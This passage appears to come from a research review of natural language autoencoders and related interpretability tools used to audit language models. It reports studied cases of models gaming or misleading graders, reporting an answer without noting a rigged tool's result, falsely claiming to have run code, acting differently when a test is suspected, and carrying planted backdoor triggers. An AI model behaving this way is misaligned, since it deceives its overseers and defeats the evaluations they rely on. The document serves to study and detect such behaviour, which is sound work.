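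For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's description with eight descriptions of other conversations. The right description won all 320 comparisons. He then compared it with versions that differed in a single claim, such as one that changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user asking about trademark compliance. Across 35 conversations, the original won 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the true rate might be no better than chance.

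The geometry explains why one false word matters so little. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the two were exactly at right angles, the new error $\theta$ would satisfy

$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ,$$

which gives $\theta \approx 22.06^\circ$. The false claim therefore increases the error by only about 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees on average, so the test penalised new wording far more than a new falsehood.

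The 60.2% figure rests on Denamganaï's assumption that the NLA's original description was true. The test required the false word in each rival description to be absent from the conversation, but did not require the word it replaced to be present. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from the released NLA for this same model were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was false, neither version was true, and even a perfect judge might do no better than chance. The experiment does show that an NLA can identify an activation almost perfectly without helping much with individual claims, but it is weaker evidence about how well the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones.

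### Changing behaviour by editing the description

The tests so far compare descriptions with texts and activations. To test a role claim, researchers have to change the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the carrot, this time in Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA described a verse that was likely to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation $h$ at the line break:

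$$\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description didn't change the rhyme in Opus, but it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where researchers had previously found the plan. The plan in Opus may therefore be at another layer or spread over several positions.

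The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The NLA's descriptions included the reward for even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and added the resulting vector at a single token, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. Random vectors had less effect.

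This is better evidence for a role claim because the edit did not mention the number Opus would choose. But the behaviour changed with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can never confirm what a description says about a state's role. One of their examples is a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose three descriptions list these words. One adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news, another that it is estimating the reader's social class, and the third adds nothing. If the listed words are enough to identify the state, all three descriptions could lead to nearly the same reconstruction. Any difference in their scores would depend on how the extra words moved the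 reconstructed vector, not on whether those words were true.

They interpret the experiment with deleted claims in the same way. A false claim close to the subject helps the reconstruction more than an unrelated one, as expected if the score measures closeness. True claims help most because they are usually the closest. The researchers deleted only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence about role claims.

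Other research suggests that reconstruction does little to make descriptions true. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, whose study Denamganaï summarises, started one NLA with descriptions full of implausible claims. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA. A judge model rated 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. The ordinary NLA's figure was 21% at the start of training, so training made its claims less plausible.

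Šekrst and Geld accept that editing a description can change behaviour, but they attribute this to the intervention rather than to the reconstruction score. They also offer a weaker interpretation of the reward experiment, in which the added vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the model responds to such information, but not that its original state was a belief about rewards. That state could have been a representation of the instructions, or a disposition to give a certain kind of answer.

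The best reply is that the description made the intervention possible. It suggested which state to change and how the behaviour should change, and the prediction could have failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld propose making this routine. An auditor would edit a claim about a state's role and see whether the reconstruction changed. If it didn't, the claim would remain unverified. If it did, the auditor could add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether its behaviour changed as the claim predicted.

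This reply works for claims that make clear predictions. The reward experiment could be made more decisive by deleting the reward without adding a penalty, so that the edit gives the model no new instruction. If Opus then returned to odd numbers, the original information about the reward must have contributed to its earlier even numbers. It would still be unclear whether to call that information a belief, but a reader doesn't need to settle this to predict what the model will do. Claims about hidden goals are harder to test, because an auditor may not know what a model with such a goal would do differently.

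### A different reward

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing what the verbalizer earns reward for. In an ordinary NLA, the reconstructor has to make a single guess at the activation. If all activations have length 1, the lowest average error it can achieve with a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu_z \rVert,$$

where $\mu_z$ is the average of the activations that would receive that description. Suppose there are only four possible activations, which point right, left, up and down. They average to zero, so the lowest error without a description is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The description has halved the possibilities and earned no reward.

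Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, which it must remove with the help of the description. Suppose the real activation points right, at (1, 0), and noise moves it to (0.55, 0.5). That point is almost as close to "up" as to "right". With this noisy copy, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose "right", so the word improves the reconstruction and earns a reward. Flow-NLA adds up this benefit over many levels of noise.

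The researchers compared the two methods on three open models. The table shows how accurately a judge model classified texts from the descriptions alone, what share of claims were unsupported or contradicted, and how many writing faults a description had on average.

| Model | Method | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted | Writing faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
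| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Ordinary NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for classification and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims still lacked support. For two of the models, the descriptions were slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. The new reward favours descriptions that convey more about the activation, so a false role claim could still earn a reward if its wording helped the reconstructor. The evaluation also left out claims about hidden computation, so it doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection.

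### What a translator may leave out

A description of a model can contain no false claims and still omit the most important fact about it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of a backdoor. Someone trains a model to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito, but in some training examples they put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and train the model to agree with the user. The finished model behaves normally until those words appear, so a tester would have to guess them to find the backdoor.

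When a backdoored model processes an ordinary prompt, its activations may contain no trace of the trigger phrase, so translating them would not reveal it. Even when the phrase is present, its effect can be hard to recognise. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The signal to switch passed through the middle and later layers, but probes trained to identify the language still classified the activations there as English.

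Other tools can find such a signal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders on Gaperon models to separate the features that detect a trigger from those that pass on the signal and those that affect the output. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so their task was easier than an auditor's would be.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their worry about backdoors speculative and say it hasn't appeared to be an obstacle in their audits. But an audit that relied on an NLA would not usually reveal what the NLA had missed.

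A translator can fail to mention something for several reasons. The information may be in a different layer. For six secret words, Bazzani and Mossing found that their basic NLA named the word more often when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. The information may also improve the reconstruction too little for the translator to include it. Or the verbalizer may need more training, since it kept getting better at naming secret words and injected concepts for most of the training run. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) similarly argues that a system may fail to rebuild the input text from activations because of its own limits, rather than because the information is missing.

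So when a translator's output includes no hidden reason, that is not evidence that the model has none, or that its reason can't be put into words. The backdoor in the Peru example, for instance, can be described in one sentence.

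## Evidence from audits of production models

In most of the tests so far, researchers knew what a translator ought to find, often because they had planted it. Auditors checking a new model before release have a harder job, because they see odd behaviour without knowing its cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases from Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in which an NLA's output suggested a cause. The auditors had no known answer to compare it with, so the value of each case depends on how they checked the suggestion by other means.

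### Answers in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, a distressed user wrote only in English, mentioned vodka, and got a reply in Russian. The word "vodka" doesn't seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian at positions before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

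They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched languages, one each to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the NLA wasn't mentioning languages at random.

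According to the descriptions, the model had taken small cues as signs that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone translates a Russian prompt into English but leaves the answer in Russian, a model trained on the pair has to guess the original language to predict the answer. The researchers later found such pairs in the data.

This is strong support, because the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the model, and the prediction could easily have failed. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* goes further and states that the data caused the replies. The most direct test of this claim would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples. The model's exact reason is also somewhat uncertain. It may have represented the user as a Russian speaker, or only that the reply should be in Russian, and the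 faulty examples could have taught it either. The model gave neither reason, though both can be stated briefly in ordinary words.

### A rigged tool and a forbidden macro

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The user would naturally assume that the answer came from the tool.

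The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 itself and gone back to that figure. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem, before it called the tool. These features outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The two methods can fail in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence that the earlier calculation produced the answer.

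The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that Opus registered the discrepancy but wasn't planning to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports the account of the arithmetic but doesn't test the part about deception, and the verbalizer may have introduced that idea.

The case from Mythos Preview has less support. During training, the model received a task that prohibited macros, short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Its output didn't mention a grader, but the NLA's descriptions did, and they described the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

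Anyone who reads the script can see that the variable is false. The NLA explanation also includes a motive, which is the hardest part to check. The reward experiment on Opus 4.6 is evidence that a Claude model can act on such a motive without mentioning it, but that experiment involved a different model and task.

Cases like these can establish that a model had a particular reason that it could have stated and didn't, and the language and tool cases do this fairly well. Because researchers tend to write up the descriptions that led to a finding, the cases don't show how often NLA descriptions mislead auditors or miss something. The published cases could look the same even if the NLA had produced nine false leads for every good one.

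### Counting signs of evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured rates in a study of evaluation awareness, in which a model represents that it is being tested. Developers care about this because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass safety tests but may misbehave in ordinary use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning in one transcript never suggested that the scenario was a test, but the NLA's description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

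The study covered 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. From each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grading model decided whether each description showed awareness of a test. It counted "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a programming benchmark, but not a mention of an Indian chemistry exam. One positive description was enough to count the whole transcript as showing awareness.

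By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, no transcript contained a statement of awareness. The blackmail test was the only evaluation where more than 5% of transcripts contained one.

The measure is very sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flags a share $p$ of descriptions, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag a share

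$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

of transcripts. An error rate of just 1% would make 39% of transcripts look aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%, which isn't enough to rule this out. The comparison with ordinary use is more reassuring, because only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions counted as aware. Both of those were conversations about designing evaluations, so the grader had probably responded to the topic. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. But a 95% confidence interval for two in 50 runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

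The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model expressed in words. Sampling explains part of the gap. If awareness shows up in only 1% of a long response's tokens, 50 random tokens will miss it 61% of the time. But the NLA's descriptions also omitted awareness at tokens right next to the passage where the model wrote about it, so more sampling wouldn't fully solve the problem.

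### Three checks, and an objection to them

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect this and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with ordinary use | Measured awareness was generally higher on evaluations |
| Adding or subtracting a vector for "this is a test" | It rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it, on all six evaluations |
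| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | It fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise |

The researchers made the vector by subtracting the model's activations on a matched prompt from those on a prompt that announced a test. This check is weaker than it looks because they added the vector at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads. A working translator should therefore mention tests more often whether or not the model has any belief about them. For the third check, they had Claude rewrite the prompts. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to know which of four compounds it was.

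Šekrst and Geld's objection about tests and ordinary use applies to the first and third checks. If the activation represented only that the prompt looks artificial, the measure would move in the same way, because evaluations look more artificial than ordinary requests and a realistic rewrite makes them look less artificial. The content claim "this activation holds the information that the prompt looks contrived" may be true even if the model has drawn no conclusion about who wrote the prompt or why.

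Some descriptions name a particular benchmark, which is more specific than "contrived", but a model can recognise a familiar format without inferring that somebody is watching. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models, found that awareness depended on the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. That counts against the simplest version of the objection, but plausibility is still a property of the prompt. The study also found that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated the awareness, even in capable models.

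A better test would separate looking artificial from being an evaluation. Researchers could use real requests that look artificial, such as a novelist's request for help with a blackmail plot, and evaluations built from real conversations. If measured awareness followed the artificial look in both cases, the objection would be right. This matters for predicting behaviour, because a model that reacts to how contrived a prompt looks might also behave unusually with real users in strange circumstances.

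Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their scores only to compare evaluations or conditions. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to a test.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and see whether an auditor can find it. This one used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit a reward model, a network that scores a model's answers during training. They first trained Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

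The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and had different tools in different runs. To win, it had to establish that the model knew that behaviours such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe were documented biases of reward models, not just find an example of one.

With only conversation and an NLA, the auditor could do this without seeing the training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that connected this to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Their features identified individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of biases the auditor found. It mainly helped the auditor explain the ones it had already seen, which is closer to stating a reason than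 to detecting a behaviour.

Other ways of finding the reason sometimes worked just as well. When the auditor could search only the early training data, it found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When the auditor could also search the later training data, it was less successful, because it assumed the fault was there and spent most of its searches on that data.

The result depended heavily on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the usual choice in the paper's other experiments, often mentioned particular biases but never connected them to reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and could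 read many true descriptions from the wrong layer without finding the model's reason.

It is also unclear where the NLA got its information. Its training text didn't mention the Oxford study, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned. The verbalizer could have detected chocolate in a recipe and supplied the rest from its weights. The researchers interpret the result as drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which is enough to win the game because the auditor has to find out what the model has learned. But the result doesn't show that this knowledge was active when the model wrote the recipe. One check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku model instructed to add chocolate. If its output still mentioned reward models, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer.

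### Reading words with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool that has less room to invent things, because no language model writes the output. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change to the activation there would change the final-layer activation at the same position and later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix,

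$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t,$$

where $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ the position of its effect. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, then by the table that normally produces word scores, ranks the whole vocabulary. Averaging matters because it picks out a general disposition to say a word, rather than the effect of an activation in one particular prompt.

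When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in activation space. The J-space is the part of a model's activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that weren't explicit in the model's output. In some tests it also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model could show malicious tendencies it had otherwise concealed. This is evidence for a role claim, because the intervention changed the model's behaviour. It suggests that a model can behave well in such a test partly because it represents the scenario as unreal. But "fictional" can describe an artificial-looking story as well as a suspected test, so removing it doesn't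 settle the objection to the NLA study.

The researchers also used the lens on two models that had been given bad habits. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appeal to the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code. The researchers knew the right interpretation in advance, but an auditor who didn't would have to work out how the words fit together. "Trick" could refer to the model's plan, a trick in the user's code or a clever programming technique.

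A training experiment gives further evidence that words a model is disposed to say can affect what it does, even when it doesn't say them. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing the representations of these words largely reversed the improvement.

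However, the lens covers only part of the model. Most features lie outside the J-space, and when researchers suppress the J-space, a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, though it struggles with more complex reasoning. The standard version of the lens also finds only concepts that fit in a single token. Content outside the J-space can still be expressible in words. For example, researchers described Haiku's line-length calculation in English, whether or not Haiku would have mentioned it.

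### Newer system cards

By the second half of 2026, Anthropic had automated much of its work with NLAs. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the abilities and risks of the new models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (which share the same weights), describes a procedure that Anthropic had already used for Claude Opus 5 in July. A Claude model reads a transcript with the help of an NLA and looks for places where the audited model's internal state differs from what it wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups.

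Two of the ten resulting patterns bear on self-explanation. In one, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the NLA suggested it had already decided before it started reasoning. If so, its written reasoning was a justification, like the manager's remark about leadership. In the other, the model answered questions about its own inner states while internally representing its answers as rehearsed.

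The card also describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. The model behaved well and never mentioned a grader, but the NLA described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Much later, the model's written reasoning briefly mentioned that the scenario might be a role-play or a test. This gives the NLA's description some independent support, but it doesn't show that the model behaved well because it took the exchange for a test.

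In the second example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no way to run code, so the transcript alone proves the claim was false. The NLA's output described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". If that description is right, the model didn't make the false claim by mistake. But a verbalizer that had learned how often chatbots invent test results might have produced the same description from the transcript's wording. Running the NLA on sessions where the model had run the code would test this possibility.

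The card doesn't treat these patterns as signs of serious misalignment. It also can't be used to estimate how often they occur in ordinary use, because the examples come from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model.

Anthropic has tried to measure both how often grader awareness occurs and what effect it has. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the earlier Fable 5 card, reports hidden awareness of a grader in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of cheating was high. In 6%, the model was actively exploiting the grader. Anthropic also steered Mythos 5, the same underlying model, against grader awareness and found that this changed how it communicated in coding tasks, which is better evidence that the awareness plays a role in the model's behavior than a description alone.

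By November, Anthropic was reporting how often evaluation awareness appeared to affect a model's choices. A judge model scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The judge can find a connection plausible without anyone having tested it, so the 43% measures only how often awareness appeared to cause a choice.

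### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Most of these cases come from Anthropic's studies of its own models. The company also trained the NLAs, chose which cases to publish, and often used other Claude models as auditors and graders. In the auditing game, it changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. It had a reasonable argument, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change could favour NLAs. Outsiders can test the method on open models, for which Anthropic has released NLAs and code, but they can't repeat the audits without access to Claude's activations.

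*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies directions for test awareness in open reasoning models and reports that steering the models along them significantly changed how safely they behaved. The effect differed between models, so auditors can't assume that test awareness always makes a model more cautious.

Researchers can also test the effect of awareness without reading activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, and they cover only one environment. They suggest that telling Fable 5.2 about a test changes its behavior,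 but they don't show whether it already suspected one in the runs without that line.

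## What oversight should do if much cannot be said

An auditor can describe a model's motive in clear English and still be unable to confirm it, as with the variable that Mythos Preview named "No_macro_used". The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and a bank that uses it still has to tell people why it refused them a loan. How far they can rely on stated reasons depends on how much of what causes a model's behaviour can be put into words. Nobody has measured this, so a sensible policy has to work tolerably well whether it is a little or a lot.

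### Treating explanations as hypotheses

Overseers could accept explanations from any source but test each one by another method before acting on it. This takes time, but it assumes only that some of a model's reasons can be stated. For claims about what an internal state does, Šekrst and Geld set the condition that something observable would have to fail if the claim were false. "The review was kinder because the user wrote the story" meets this condition, but "the model is weighing how to respond" doesn't, because it fits whatever the model does next.

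The test also has to be independent of whatever made the explanation look good. Their example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts accepted the performance. Then Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed, because he had been responding to the questioners' posture. More correct answers to questioners who knew the answers would never have revealed this.

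Šekrst and Geld would also require stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. A researcher looking for ideas can work from an untested description, but an audit should record a claim about a state's purpose only after it has passed an intervention test. Until then, they would list the claim as a hypothesis, alongside the translator's error rate on checkable claims, which they treat as the minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check.

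This policy suits ordinary behaviour, such as replies in the wrong language. It is hardest to apply to hidden aims, because a test needs a situation where a model with the aim and a model without it would act differently. Suppose a model would sabotage its successor only if it were certain nobody was watching. It might behave like an honest model in every test auditors could build, whether or not they removed the state they suspected.

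An untested claim that a model has a hidden aim can still justify precautions, such as withholding a permission or delaying a release, if their drawbacks are small compared with the possible harm. But if an untested description mentions nothing suspicious, that is a poor reason to lift a restriction.

Translators may also contribute less to this process than they seem to. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the replies in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, though this may have been easier because the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. Even so, auditors could sometimes start with a cheap guess and spend their budget on testing it.

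### Testing explanations by their predictions

An explanation can be useful even if nobody can check it against the model's internals, provided it helps people predict what the model will do when the input changes. This policy assumes that enough of the reason can be stated to support predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the benefit as the share of prediction errors that explanations remove. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of predictions made without explanations and $A_1$ is the accuracy with them,

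$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

Explanations that raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, have a gain of 0.3.

Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Models' own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. But 5% to 15% of self-explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the principle can't have been its whole reason.

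Explanations may raise human readers' confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance in such a small study, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. GPT-4 is old, and newer models may explain themselves better. Still, a reviewer who becomes much more confident but hardly more accurate is probably a worse safeguard.

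Karvonen and colleagues ran a harder test using mostly real conversations with chatbots. One user wanted an explanation of a script containing this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When an automated investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30, so the names had apparently misled it. The investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, found thousands of odd behaviours like this one and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt for each, which cost about one or two dollars per behaviour.

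The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. Those mentions are content claims, but predicting an edit's effect required a role claim. For the edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect only 0.6% of the time.

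The same tools have helped auditors find flaws that researchers planted. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw often shows up as something foreign to the prompt, such as a secret word, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the prompt. Their test also barred interventions, which would have come close to running the experiment whose result the model had to predict. Its results are therefore not evidence against attribution graphs combined with interventions.

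Training can improve predictions of this kind. Models trained to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour also got better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, which they had not practised. A different model trained on the same data did equally well, so the skill doesn't seem to depend on a model's access to its own internals. Training models to write full explanations worked less well, because strong predictors relied on confident details that were often wrong.

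In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tell a model that a simulator will use its written reasoning to predict its answers to altered questions, so it should include everything that matters. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a method that Hase and Potts tested gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A good score on planted hints is therefore weak evidence that a model will explain its everyday answers well.

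Anyone who can edit the prompt can test how the model's output changes instead of trusting a prediction. An explanation is then most useful for suggesting which edit to try. Explanations would be more valuable where nobody can run the test, but those are the cases with the least evidence.

### Training models to be easier to read

If a model's states are hard to put into words, developers could change the model instead of the translator. Hiskias Dingeto tries this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, after first testing how an ordinary NLA handles specific facts. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in the descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher, but the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

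Dingeto then trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. In all five runs with the standard method, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false words in the descriptions. Those words were of little use to a second reconstructor that had never seen that pair's descriptions. Paraphrase tests on full-size NLAs have found little sign of such codes, so they may occur only in small systems or be too rare for those tests to detect.

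Two obvious repairs failed. The first trained the model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, but this erased facts that a probe could previously read from the activations. The second rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The verbalizer learned to raise its score by merging and rearranging sentences, but the reconstruction depended on no more of the individual claims than before.

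The method that worked, called RECAP, adds simple classifiers to the model while it trains. Each reads an activation and has to give a chosen fact about the text, such as whether a certain word has appeared. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi$ for the classifiers' weights, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}(\theta, \phi).$$

The first term penalises poor predictions of the next token, the second penalises wrong answers from the classifiers, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Since the second term also depends on $\theta$, the model learns to store the facts where a simple classifier can read them. On the artificial scenes, new NLAs for these models got the chosen facts right almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

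RECAP worked only in part on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. With 64 chosen words, a newly trained probe detected whether a word had appeared in the text, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the ordinary model. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, which means it gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. This rise could be chance. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 13% to 18% less probability. When an NLA for the model named words from the text, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. So after the training, a probe could read the states much better than the NLA could put them into words.

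The probe can still catch a translator's mistakes. Dingeto simulated an adversary who replaced a true word in a description with the false word that lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that a false word usually causes. The probe still detected the false words with an AUC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but it did no better than chance on the ordinary model.

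RECAP covers only facts that developers choose in advance, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. It also does not establish role claims. Changing the stored facts barely affected Pythia's behaviour, so a model could store facts clearly where the classifiers read them and do its reasoning elsewhere. Nobody has tried the method on a frontier model.

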